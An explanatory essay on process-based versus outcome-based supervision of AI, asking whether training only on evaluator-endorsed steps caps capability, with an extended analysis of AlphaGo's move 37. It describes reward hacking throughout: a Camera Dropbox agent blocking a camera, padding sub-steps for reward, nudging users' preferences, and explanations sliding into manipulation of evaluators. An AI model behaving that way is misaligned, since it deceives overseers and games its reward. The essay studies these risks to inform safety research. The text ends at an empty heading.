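# Does training AI only on steps people can endorse limit what it can do?

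## Background: rewarding steps and rewarding results

Process supervision trains an AI system on judgements of its individual steps, such as the lines of a proof, the moves in a game or the actions of a software agent. Outcome supervision instead trains it on the final result. Some AI safety researchers favour process supervision because rewarding only steps that people find sensible gives the system less incentive to learn schemes they would find alarming. The objection is that the same restriction may stop it from learning anything brilliant that people would not have recognised in advance. The usual example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first took the move for a blunder.

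Both kinds of training usually rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a number (the reward) and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. The system's policy is its rule for choosing what to do in a given situation, and training changes that rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the whole stream:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

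Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ is the reward for the next step, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. An action that brings no immediate reward can therefore be worth learning if it leads to rewards later.

A language model's actions are pieces of text. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator can judge this reasoning line by line, but it may not match the computation inside the network.

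In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, an essay for the research organisation Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) describe an AI business adviser that makes decisions about trades, product launches and hiring. Its developers could train it on business returns, so that it learns whatever looks good in hindsight. Or they could train it to make decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, perhaps with AI tools to help the supervisor think. If the adviser recommended closing a profitable product line, outcome supervision would score the recommendation by the company's accounts two years later, even if nobody had found it sensible. Under process supervision, the supervisor would read and rate the recommendation when it was made.

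In foresight approval, an evaluator predicts how useful a step will be without seeing what follows, and that prediction is the reward. A step is endorsable if the evaluator, which may be a person, a model, or people helped by models, would rate it as good at that point. The endorsability ceiling is the best performance a system can reach when only endorsable steps earn reward.

The answer depends largely on what counts as a step. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a process-based system as one that breaks its task into parts people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, notes that Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, uses the same name for something looser. In Karnofsky's version, the system may brainstorm for five hours in a way nobody can follow, provided it has no contact with the outside world during that time.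 It then proposes, say, an email, which auditors judge before anyone sends it. Only the proposal has to make sense to the auditors, so this requirement would restrict what the system can propose but not how it finds proposals.

### Why safety researchers want it

Part of Stuhlmüller and Byun's case for process supervision is practical and has little to do with danger. Outcome data are expensive or impossible to collect for some of the tasks they care about most, such as forecasts over decades, policy and AI alignment research. Where there are no outcome data to train on, process supervision can hardly limit what a model can do.

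The rest of the case for process supervision concerns reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. An AI adviser trained on reported returns might learn that booking revenue early raises the figure as reliably as good decisions do, and outcome supervision would reinforce the trick. Stuhlmüller and Byun fear an extreme version of this, in which very capable systems find it easier to compromise sensors or corrupt institutions than to do the work. Under process supervision, the supervisor can refuse credit for a step like this even if it would improve the score.

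*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction, which has an incentive to nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. An assistant trained on ratings of its individual actions might still nudge them, but training would not select for the nudging, because the change in users' preferences would not raise the reward for the action that caused it.

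This protection is incomplete because the evaluator can be fooled. Byrnes accepts that such training teaches a system to make proposals that look better to auditors than they are. He thinks this habit is much less dangerous than seeking power in the world, which seems right as long as the auditors are careful. The method's own advocates also worried about lost capability from the start. Stuhlmüller and Byun write that one could almost always do better on any single metric by training the whole system end to end. In vision and language processing, end-to-end systems did displace the structured ones.

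### Three uses of step judgements

Developers can put step judgements to work in three ways, and the ceiling objection bears on them very unequally.

A process reward model, also called a step verifier, is a second model trained to score steps. Developers can use it to pick one of many complete solutions written by the first model. This does not change the first model. The verifier may pass over a strange and excellent solution, but the first model can still produce it, and developers can train the first model on outcomes beforehand.

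When step scores are added to an outcome reward, they help train the model that writes the steps, but training can still favour a step the evaluator dislikes. Suppose a ten-step solution earns up to 0.4 from its average step score and 0.6 for a correct answer. Scoring one step at zero instead of one lowers the reward by 0.04, so training still favours the disliked step if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about seven percentage points.

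According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), maximising accumulated step reward leads to the best outcomes if and only if every action with the highest accumulated step reward is also best for the outcome. Designers who have an outcome reward can guarantee this with potential-based shaping, in which the intermediate rewards cancel out over a whole run. Mixing step and outcome rewards carelessly can cause other problems. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a 40/60 blend similar to the one above, but with the 60 per cent coming from a verifier's verdict on the whole solution. Models learned to split simple operations into needless sub-steps to collect more step reward, and the blend performed worst of the reward schemes tested.

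**Step-only training** passes no reward from later results back to earlier steps. In the formula above, γ is zero and only r₁ remains. A step that the evaluator marks down has no other source of credit, so the endorsability ceiling applies in full only here. Ordinary reinforcement learning with step scores is different, though easily confused with step-only training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) stress in *MONA*, a paper on one form of step-only training, that if the algorithm adds up step scores over a whole run, an early step can still earn credit by making later steps easier to score well on.

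The source of the step scores matters as much as the algorithm. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), the scores mostly come either from human annotators or from sampled continuations, where a program finishes the solution many times from a given step and counts how often the answer is right. The second method is called process supervision, but it scores steps by their outcomes, so a step that baffles people still scores high if it usually leads to the right answer. Such scores don't limit an AI to steps people can endorse, but they also lack the protection that made step judgements attractive to safety researchers.

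### The first experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a natural-language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often human checkers found at least one wrong step. For the step verifier, annotators compared the model's attempts with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, which gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem.

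| Training of the writer | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
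| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome-trained scores | Outcome-trained verifier | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Step verifier | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Process and outcome supervision led to similar accuracy on final answers, though outcome supervision needed only one to four tokens of label per question, compared with hundreds for a full human solution. The two differed more in the quality of the reasoning they produced. One model trained on final answers claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" while correctly working out that a man uses 12 face masks in two days.

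The last row of the table is the closest to step-only training. At each point, the training procedure generated 96 candidate next steps, kept the one the verifier scored highest and continued from there. The model then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. It did about as well as the version trained on outcome-based scores, with differences well within the noise. This is no evidence against a ceiling, because few steps in school arithmetic are both excellent and hard to understand. The verifier also didn't reflect human judgement alone, because the team had so few step labels that they started it from the weights of the outcome-trained verifier.

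The two signals were also hard to separate. The outcome-trained verifier agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the verifier found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related effect in newer models, which got better at checking steps when trained only on outcomes.

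In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (the MATH dataset) and far more labels (about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions). For each of 500 held-out problems, the model wrote 1,860 solutions and a verifier chose one. The step verifier's choice was right on 78.2 per cent of problems, against 72.4 per cent for an outcome-trained verifier and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote.

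The two verifiers had been trained on quite different data, so the team ran a more controlled test on smaller models. They trained both kinds of verifier on the same solutions and used the large step verifier in place of human labellers. The verifiers trained on step labels performed better at every quantity of data. Lightman and colleagues suggest the reason is credit assignment, since a step label shows where a solution went wrong and not just that it did. They also think the earlier near-tie fits their results, in which a little step supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

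OpenAI announced this work in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which reported that process supervision performed better than outcome supervision and also rewarded the model for reasoning in ways that people approve of. Researchers call the performance lost by using a safer method an alignment tax. OpenAI wrote that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics.

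The ceiling objection would have little support if that result held everywhere, but Lightman and colleagues used step scores only to choose among finished solutions. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote those solutions. The experiment therefore shows that step scores are good at finding correct solutions in a large set, but not how well a model performs after training only on endorsed steps.

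People could also judge the steps in mathematics at this level. The labelling rules required an acceptable step to be correct, reasonable and limited to computations that are easy to verify, and the labellers could see the correct final answer. One problem asked for a simplification of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The model found the right sequence of trigonometric identities in only about one attempt in a thousand, but the step verifier picked out a correct solution. Anyone with a textbook can check each line of such a solution. So a step verifier can recognise solutions that are much better than the model's usual output, provided that their quality shows in the individual lines.

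Later results have somewhat weakened the performance case for rewarding steps. Jia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible behaviours. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that outcome rewards still dominate, and they judge checks against known answers harder to game than learned step scores.

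Uesato and colleagues had themselves warned that mathematics is a favorable test for process supervision, which rewards steps rather than results. A wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding steps and rewarding answers encourage similar behavior. In other work, a bad step, such as manipulating a user, may improve the measured result. Their example of a harder domain is the layout of computer chips. Engineers can measure the power consumption and area of a finished layout and train a system on those numbers, but supervising the design process would take detailed expert knowledge. They argue that for process supervision to be competitive in general, people must understand more than they now do, with help from AI or by other means.

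## The argument for a ceiling, premise by premise

Silver and Sutton (2025) state the ceiling objection bluntly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They write that relying on foresight approval by human experts, which they call human prejudgement, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater underappreciates.

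Silver and Sutton prefer what they call grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment. A health assistant might learn from its user's resting heart rate, a language tutor from exam results, and a system searching for new materials from measurements of tensile strength. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake they ate was tasty. Silver and Sutton accept training on that report, but they object to training on an expert's judgment of the recipe before anyone has baked it.

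Written out in full, the argument for a ceiling has four premises:

1. Step-only training rewards a step only as far as the evaluator rates it good in advance.
2. Some good steps would not get such a rating.
3. Much of the most valuable superhuman performance depends on those steps.
4. No other training signal makes up for the loss.

If all four premises are true, a system trained this way will fall well short of the best performance it could have reached. Evaluators will probably overlook some good steps, but it is much less clear how much performance depends on those steps, or whether a system could acquire it some other way.

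### The separate limit on imitation

This ceiling is different from the limit on systems that learn by imitating people. An imitator learns to produce what people produce, so it struggles to go beyond them. A system trained on step judgements has to produce what people can recognise as good, which includes a lot that they could not have produced. For example, someone who would never have solved a crossword clue may see at once that a suggested answer is right. An AI that imitated this person would leave the clue blank, but one rewarded by their judgement could learn to solve it.

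Silver and Sutton describe both limits. They suggest that an AI trained 300 years ago on human thoughts and expert answers might have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms. They also suggest that people got beyond each older way of thinking only by running experiments. Under step-only training, an AI of that period could in principle have gone beyond Newton, but only if it could persuade its evaluators before anyone tested its ideas by experiment.

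Commentary often mentions only the limit on imitation. Physics World (2025) reports a talk in which Silver argued that giving an AI the knowledge people already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* uses "ceiling" to mean that developers will run out of good human data. A shortage of human text is a reason to expect imitation to stall, but it doesn't affect how well people can judge a step that an AI proposes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, step-only training does at least as well as perfectly imitating an expert.

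### What the training rewards

The first premise is close to a definition. Byrnes criticises Karnofsky's version, in which auditors judge only a small fraction of the AI's proposals, before anyone carries them out, and their verdicts are the only training signal. Byrnes wrote this before the MONA paper appeared, but one of that paper's authors confirmed in an online discussion of MONA that the idea is the same.

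Byrnes asks readers to picture an AI trained like this as a worker who believes, just before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge the unsent email at the gates of heaven. This worker cares about the email's effects only so far as the boss can foresee them. The world carries on after the worker presses Send, but the worker believes the same thing about the next email. Byrnes warns against picturing the AI as an employee who doesn't care about the company, because even a lazy employee cares a little that someone will read an email and reply to it.

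How much this restricts the AI depends on the question the evaluator tries to answer. The strictest question Farquhar and colleagues describe is whether a step would help if the evaluator had to finish the task personally. They expect it will more often be right to ask the looser question of how useful the step would be if the AI carried on with the task. The evaluator can then give credit to steps they could not have followed up themselves. For example, a hospital manager can see the sense in ordering a scan that only a radiologist could read.

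At the other end of the range, the evaluator plays out the whole task in the real world and bases approval on the result. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, so the first premise no longer holds and the safety benefit is lost. An evaluator can also depart only slightly from pure foresight. In the same discussion, one of the MONA researchers recommended that the evaluator of an AI that operates a computer should see the immediate effect of each action, mostly to avoid silly mistakes.

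### Picking the useful step out of a crowd

Byrnes cites move 37, but he also makes a broader criticism, which covers steps that the evaluator would be happy to accept.

In his example, an AI designing an aircraft proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel, which affects how strong and brittle the steel is. An evaluator would probably find nothing wrong with the email. But emails asking about the coating on the bolts, the width of the thread or the supplier's testing schedule would have looked just as sensible. Perhaps only the question about tempering would help, because of something the AI worked out weeks earlier about a joint in the wing.

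Byrnes argues that the evaluator must be able, in principle, to find the one email that advances the project among 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar ones, rather than just accept it when shown it.

This follows from the way the AI learns. It gets no reward for a finished aircraft. If the evaluator gives all 1,000 emails nine out of ten, the AI gets the same reward for sending the useful one as for sending any other. An AI choosing at random would send the useful one once in 1,000 attempts, and more training of the same kind would not improve the odds. The project could stall even though the evaluator had approved of every step.

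The standard is probably somewhat stricter than training requires. Training combines many judgements, so the evaluator doesn't have to identify the best email every time. If useful emails score even slightly higher on average, the AI can gradually learn to prefer them. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but consistent blind spots don't. For example, an evaluator who doesn't know that tempering matters will miss the point of the email every time.

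Byrnes expects blind spots like this to be common because the evaluator lacks context. The AI has worked on the aircraft from the start, whereas the evaluator looks at only a single step. The evaluator would have to understand much of the design so far, as well as some aerospace engineering and metallurgy, to see why the tempering temperature matters. Byrnes thinks the project would go much worse than if the evaluator had run it, unless the evaluation were so thorough that it amounted to redoing much of the project. He doubts that this would be practical.

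An obvious remedy is to have the AI explain its proposal. It could write that a wing joint is close to its limit and that bolts tempered at too high a temperature would be too weak for it. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that they can help the AI win approval for a bad step. Byrnes expects explanations to become more elaborate over time and turn into subtle manipulation, or even disinformation where the evaluator can't check the facts. Explanations should therefore help most where checking a claim is much easier than coming up with it. An engineer could check the load on the joint in an afternoon, but might need months to check a claim that rests on hundreds of earlier design choices.

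Steps that gather information are even harder to judge, because their value depends on what the AI doesn't yet know. Byrnes imagines an AI trying to design cheaper lidar, laser-based sensors that some cars use to measure distances. It proposes to spend $225 on the American national standard for laser safety, explaining that it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses. The evaluator can check whether the document covers this question, but not whether the AI already knows the answer. The AI may have read it elsewhere, and training rewards whichever explanation scores best, whether or not it is true.

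The evaluator could ask whether a person would be unsure at this point, but Byrnes thinks the answer is a poor guide to whether the AI is. The AI has the history of the project, while the evaluator has more time for each step and a lifetime of other experience. Training will therefore favour purchases that look likely to help a confused AI over those that would clear up this AI's actual confusion. A wasted $225 hardly matters, but much of a long project consists of finding out what one doesn't know. Byrnes accepts that researchers could solve the problem if they could read the AI's uncertainty directly from its internal workings.

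There is a little experimental evidence of how much a weak evaluator reduces an agent's performance. *MONA* includes a grid-based game called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can collect extra reward by blocking the camera that watches the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) compared ideal approval scores with scores from learned evaluators. With ideal scores, the agent behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. With the best learned evaluator, it was never seen to cheat but behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, which illustrates how an agent can avoid cheating and still fail to do the job. The runs were small pilots and the low figure may reflect too little optimisation, so the gap does not measure a ceiling.

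### How much of the value is out of reach

The third premise is that the steps hidden by these blind spots are often important. It is the hardest of the four to assess, because superhuman work doesn't have to involve steps that puzzle people. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an AI under step-only training could work at a speed and scale that people can't match, or come up with a new strategy and explain why it would work. An AI that checked 10,000 prescriptions overnight would outperform any pharmacist without doing anything a pharmacist would find odd.

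The third premise also requires that no ordinary route lead to roughly the same result. Suppose the evaluator never sees the point of asking about tempering. The AI could propose a strength test on a sample of bolts, which any engineer would approve, and the test might reveal the same weakness a month later. The project would then be delayed, but it would still produce an aircraft.

A month could still matter in a race. Byrnes compares two teams, one whose chief executive insists on this kind of supervision and one whose chief executive allows anything that makes the AI more powerful. He defines the loss from supervision as how much more powerful the second team's AI would be. By that measure, a slower but acceptable route counts as a loss.

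Silver and Sutton's examples suggest that many of the missed steps would be ordinary ones, quite unlike move 37. Even an experienced teacher may not know which of two explanations will work better for a particular pupil, and a good cook may not know which of two recipes people will prefer, but trying both would easily settle the question. A system trained on results could learn thousands of small facts like these, and together they might be worth more than an occasional brilliant move.

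### Other ways to acquire the ability

The argument also assumes that nothing else in training makes up for what the evaluator misses. This is doubtful for language models, which learn a great deal before anyone rewards their steps. In pretraining, they learn to predict enormous quantities of text, much of it written by competent people. A pretrained model would therefore not choose among 1,000 emails at random. If it already picked the useful one a fifth of the time, a reward that didn't distinguish between the emails would leave that rate roughly unchanged, and the model would still be useful.

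Byrnes writes in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, and that the usual training on human ratings already resembles MONA. People rate single responses, and the model gets no reward for where the conversation goes later. He says this training makes models more polite and relevant but slightly less insightful and competent. Chatbots have still been useful, so a system can evidently do useful work without learning from long-term results. Byrnes adds that newer training, which rewards models for answers that a program can check, may lose its resemblance to MONA as researchers trade safety for capability.

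Results can also guide an AI without serving as rewards. When the bolt supplier replies, the AI can read the reply and change the design, and the evaluator can consider it when judging the next step. Step-only training allows both and only prevents the reply from reinforcing the decision to send the email.

Developers could also let in a limited amount of learning from results. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version in which the AI maximises the task's own rewards over a fixed number of further steps, M, plus the evaluator's approval of the position after that:

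rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + … + γᴹrᵢ₊ᴹ + Aᵢ₊ᴹ₊₁

Here r is the reward from the task, γ is the discount factor, i is the current step, and A is the evaluator's forecast of how useful things will be from that step on. Under this rule, a step that the evaluator doesn't see the value of can still get credit if it leads to task reward within M steps.

In Camera Dropbox, looking further ahead tended to improve the agent's performance, and it became necessary when the evaluator's forecasts were poor. It also made the agent more likely to find the trick of blocking the camera. Even with very noisy forecasts, there was a setting at which the agent performed well without cheating. This was a toy problem with a known trick, and developers of a real system would not know in advance how far ahead was too far. Still, the result suggests that developers could recover some of the lost performance by giving up some safety.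 That would help least with steps that take months or years to pay off.

### Losing some performance or nearly all of it

The argument has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that step-only training sacrifices some performance. Farquhar and colleagues, who propose the method, accept this. They write that they give up on incomprehensible plans that happen to be very good, and they think move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA. They don't recommend the method for current systems, but they consider the sacrifice worthwhile for AI that is far more capable than people.

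They also write that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning almost by definition, since it doesn't aim for the highest total reward. That doesn't establish even the weak version, because a higher score doesn't always mean better work. In one of their experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on their own tests, but models trained with MONA wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests. The weak version is true where the measure of success is sound, as it is in Go.

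In the strong version of the argument, the loss of capability is "potentially infinite", by which Byrnes means that this kind of AI "just plain can't do anything of significance". His case for this depends much more on the bolts and the laser standard than on move 37. An AI could be excellent at Go without ever playing move 37, but if it can't tell which email to send, it may never finish the aircraft. The strong version is true only if evaluators regularly fail at ordinary steps and the AI has no other source of good habits.

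One of the MONA researchers answered a similar worry in the online discussion with the example of an AI booking a restaurant table. An inattentive evaluator might approve a click on the menu link. The AI's next two steps should then be to go back and to click on the booking link, since the evaluator can see what has already happened and is unlikely to make the same mistake twice in a row. The researcher expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. This answer is good for tasks in which mistakes soon become obvious, but less convincing for the aircraft, where nobody may notice for months that the AI has been asking the wrong questions.

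Byrnes also limits his claim to a particular kind of future AI, which he assumes will learn mainly by reinforcement. It would have one component that chooses actions, another that learns to predict how well things will turn out, and a learned model of the world for planning. He puts learning in the human brain in the same broad category. An AI like this would have much less of the ready-made competence that language models get from pretraining, so weak guidance from the evaluator would reduce its capability far more. Byrnes says that his view may not apply to language models, and in 2023 he thought existing AI might lose no capability or even gain some. He also worried that he had missed good replies to his objections. In 2025 he still ruled out MONA, mainly because of its effect on capability.

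The strong version is therefore a conjecture about a type of AI that Byrnes says has not been invented yet. The usefulness of chatbots is evidence against extending the conjecture to language models. Whether the strong version would hold for the research needed to make AI safe is a separate question.

Someone can accept a ceiling and still reject training on results. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that superhuman ability will come from experience, but he thinks their plan for controlling such systems would fail. Silver and Sutton suggest that an AI asked to improve someone's fitness could learn from measurements such as the person's step count. Byrnes replies that the AI could get a higher reward by attaching the person's step counter to a paint shaker.

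## Move 37 and what it shows

Move 37 comes from a game of Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. AlphaGo won the first game.

In the second game, on 10 March, AlphaGo played black. Its 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, further from the edge than players usually do. A contributor to *What was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes how Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating live, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else. He seems to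 have assumed that someone had entered the move wrongly. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that some people watching thought it was a glitch.

Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers. He was also puzzled at first, but said that after about ten seconds he could see how the move fitted in. The game lasted almost five hours, and Lee resigned after 211 moves. According to the American Go E-Journal, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said AlphaGo had rated its chances of winning as high from about halfway through, when professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead.

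### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A typical position in Go has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can work through every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrowed the search. It covers the version that beat Fan Hui. The version that beat Lee was similar, with larger networks and more training.

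AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves by giving each legal move in a position a probability. The developers trained this network on 30 million positions from games between strong human players on an online server. It learned to predict the move the human had made, which it did correctly 57 per cent of the time.

A second network estimated each player's chance of winning from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each taken from a different game the program had played against itself and paired with that game's result.

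A tree search then combined the two. AlphaGo simulated many possible continuations from the current position, and at each point in a simulation it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the simulations that have gone through that move, P is the probability from the first network, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. The bonus u steers the search towards moves a person would be likely to play, but a move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it.

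Suppose the first network gives an obvious move a probability of 40 per cent and a strange one 1 in 10,000. After the search has tried the obvious move 3,999 times, that move's bonus is proportional to 0.4/4,000, the same as the strange move's bonus before the search has tried it. If the search then tries the strange move and the resulting positions look good, the move's Q rises and the search returns to it more often.

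When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged two evaluations of it. One came from the second network, and the other was the result of playing the game out to the end with fast, rough moves. AlphaGo then used the average to update its estimate of every move that had led to the position. When the search ended, it played the move it had tried most often.

Silver and colleagues also trained the move-proposing network further by having it play against itself. The new version beat the old one in more than 80 per cent of games, but the old one worked better inside the search. The researchers suggest this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves. So when AlphaGo astonished the professionals, it was choosing among moves proposed by a model of human play.

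### What "1 in 10,000" measures

After the match, Google wrote that the chance of a human playing move 37 had been 1 in 10,000. That number comes from the network trained to predict human moves. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so someone placing a stone at random would have chosen that point roughly 30 times as often as the network predicted a strong player would.

The figure is an estimate and would be hard to check, since nobody has a collection of 10,000 human games that reached the same position. It also measures only how likely people were to come up with the move, not how good the move was or how many professionals would have approved of it if someone had suggested it and given them time to think. It is therefore evidence about the limit on imitation, but only weak evidence about the endorsability ceiling.

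The 1 in 10,000 figure for move 37 doesn't show that a human couldn't have come up with the move. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same figure for move 78 of the fourth game, a move Lee played that helped him win.

### How good the move was

Stronger programs have since examined the game. The best known is KataGo, which would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same move as AlphaGo, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019).

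In *What was so great about move 37*, KataGo's main developer reports that a recent version of its network gives the move a probability of about 25 per cent before any search. This figure isn't directly comparable with AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000, because KataGo's network learns to predict the program's own best play, while AlphaGo's learned to predict human moves. But it does mean that the move is an ordinary candidate for a modern program. The developer added that KataGo's assessment of the game hardly changes over that move and the next few, that Black had other moves that were about equally good, and that Lee's reply was fine. Another contributor, also relying on KataGo, called the move very good but not optimal.

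DeepMind's Hassabis (2026) gives a different account in *From games to biology and beyond*. He calls the move decisive and says that about 100 moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Both accounts can be partly true, since a stone can turn out to be useful even if other moves would have worked just as well. But if the move had decided the game, KataGo's assessment should have shifted. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an analysis on a University at Buffalo website, cites expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. It suggests that the move hurt Lee mainly psychologically, and notes that he was short of time by the last quarter of the game.

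An evaluator who vetoed move 37 would therefore have done AlphaGo very little harm in that game. The objection holds only if evaluators would veto many moves like this one and the losses would add up. KataGo's developer gives some support for this, saying that Go programs often suggest moves that professionals might not consider but that are very slightly better on average.

### Predicting people and beating them

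AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, allows a comparison across whole games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It learned without any human games, starting with random moves and playing against itself. At each turn it ran a tree search, and its network then learned to match the moves the search selected and to predict who would win.

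After three days and 4.9 million training games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of its games against the version that had beaten Lee, using the same time limits as in Seoul.

The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was better than AlphaGo Zero's at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting to learn. Silver and colleagues conclude that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy different in kind from human play.

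Predicting strong players' moves well is quite different from playing Go well. That is a serious problem for imitation, and the AlphaGo Zero paper says that expert data may limit how well systems trained to copy it can perform. But starting from human data need not hold a program back if the program then learns from results. AlphaGo Master trained first on human games and then by playing against itself, and it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

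None of these programs learned from people's judgements of moves that those people hadn't thought of themselves. A professional might have approved of many of AlphaGo Zero's moves on sight. The program rediscovered much of what people already knew about Go, including standard corner sequences, though it came to prefer some new ones. If the proof by Farquhar and colleagues that step-only training at least matches imitation carried over to Go, a player trained that way would be weaker than AlphaGo Zero by at most as much as the human-trained player was, and possibly by much less.

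In *Go Lives*, Lantz reports a later match in which Shin Jinseo, the top human player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo. Lantz describes this as a slight advantage, roughly one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the next two. This suggests that the best programs are about two stones stronger than the best human, though three games are not many and Shin belongs to a generation that has trained with Go programs.

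Whether that is a lot depends on what the program is for. A small but reliable advantage can be enough to win nearly every game between otherwise even players, as Master's 60–0 record shows. Losing that advantage would hardly matter to someone who only wanted very good Go. The ceiling would matter most where AI systems compete directly, as in trading or war, and less where the work only has to be good enough.

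### Approval after the event

Farquhar and colleagues write that a human overseer could not have predicted how advantageous move 37 was, but that people understood it was brilliant after the game. On this account, the professionals lacked foresight. That is a less serious problem than a move nobody could ever understand, because an evaluator can be shown what is likely to follow or given more time, and Fan Hui apparently needed only ten seconds.

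However, approving of the move after the game is weak evidence of understanding it. By then everyone knew that AlphaGo had won, so some of the admiration may have been trust in the winner. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could give a practical explanation of the move in words, because it depends on a general sense of which positions are better. A fairer test would be to show professionals a mix of surprising moves, some good and some bad, without telling them the results, and see whether they could tell which were good.

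Hindsight is also unusually reliable in Go, because the rules determine who has won and no sequence of moves can make a lost game count as a win. Farquhar and colleagues stress that move 37 was very good only because Go's reward is perfectly specified. Where the reward might be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery, or it could have led the system into unfamiliar situations where the reward no longer matches what people want. They argue that people may not be able to tell which has happened, or even notice that they need to ask. Go is therefore close to the best possible case for training on results, and the success of move 37 is a poor guide to how often a business decision that nobody understands would turn out well.

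### An evaluator that approved in advance

AlphaGo's own search rated move 37 highly and chose it before anyone saw what followed, even though the network trained on human games gave it a very low probability. If the evaluator in step-only training had been a professional with access to that search, they could have given the move a good score before Lee replied.

Search can make a network play much better. Silver and colleagues rated the fully trained AlphaGo Zero at 3,055 points when it played the move its network ranked highest and at 5,185 when it searched, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. In this respect search is a simple model of amplified evaluation, in which an evaluator uses extra help to recognise more good steps. AlphaGo Zero's training also resembled process supervision in one way, because its network learned which moves to make from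 the search results at each turn rather than directly from who won.

But the search could evaluate moves well only because it used a network trained on the results of millions of finished games. Training on results had moved from the system that chose the moves to the one that evaluated them.

In Go this is harmless, because a program can play practice games against itself and the rules determine exactly what position each move leads to. Searching through imagined games still counts as foresight, since the program doesn't observe what the move leads to in the real game. No comparable simulator exists for running a company or designing an aircraft. An evaluator for those tasks would have to learn from real results, which arrive slowly and can be misleading, or rely on human judgement.

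### Strange moves that lose

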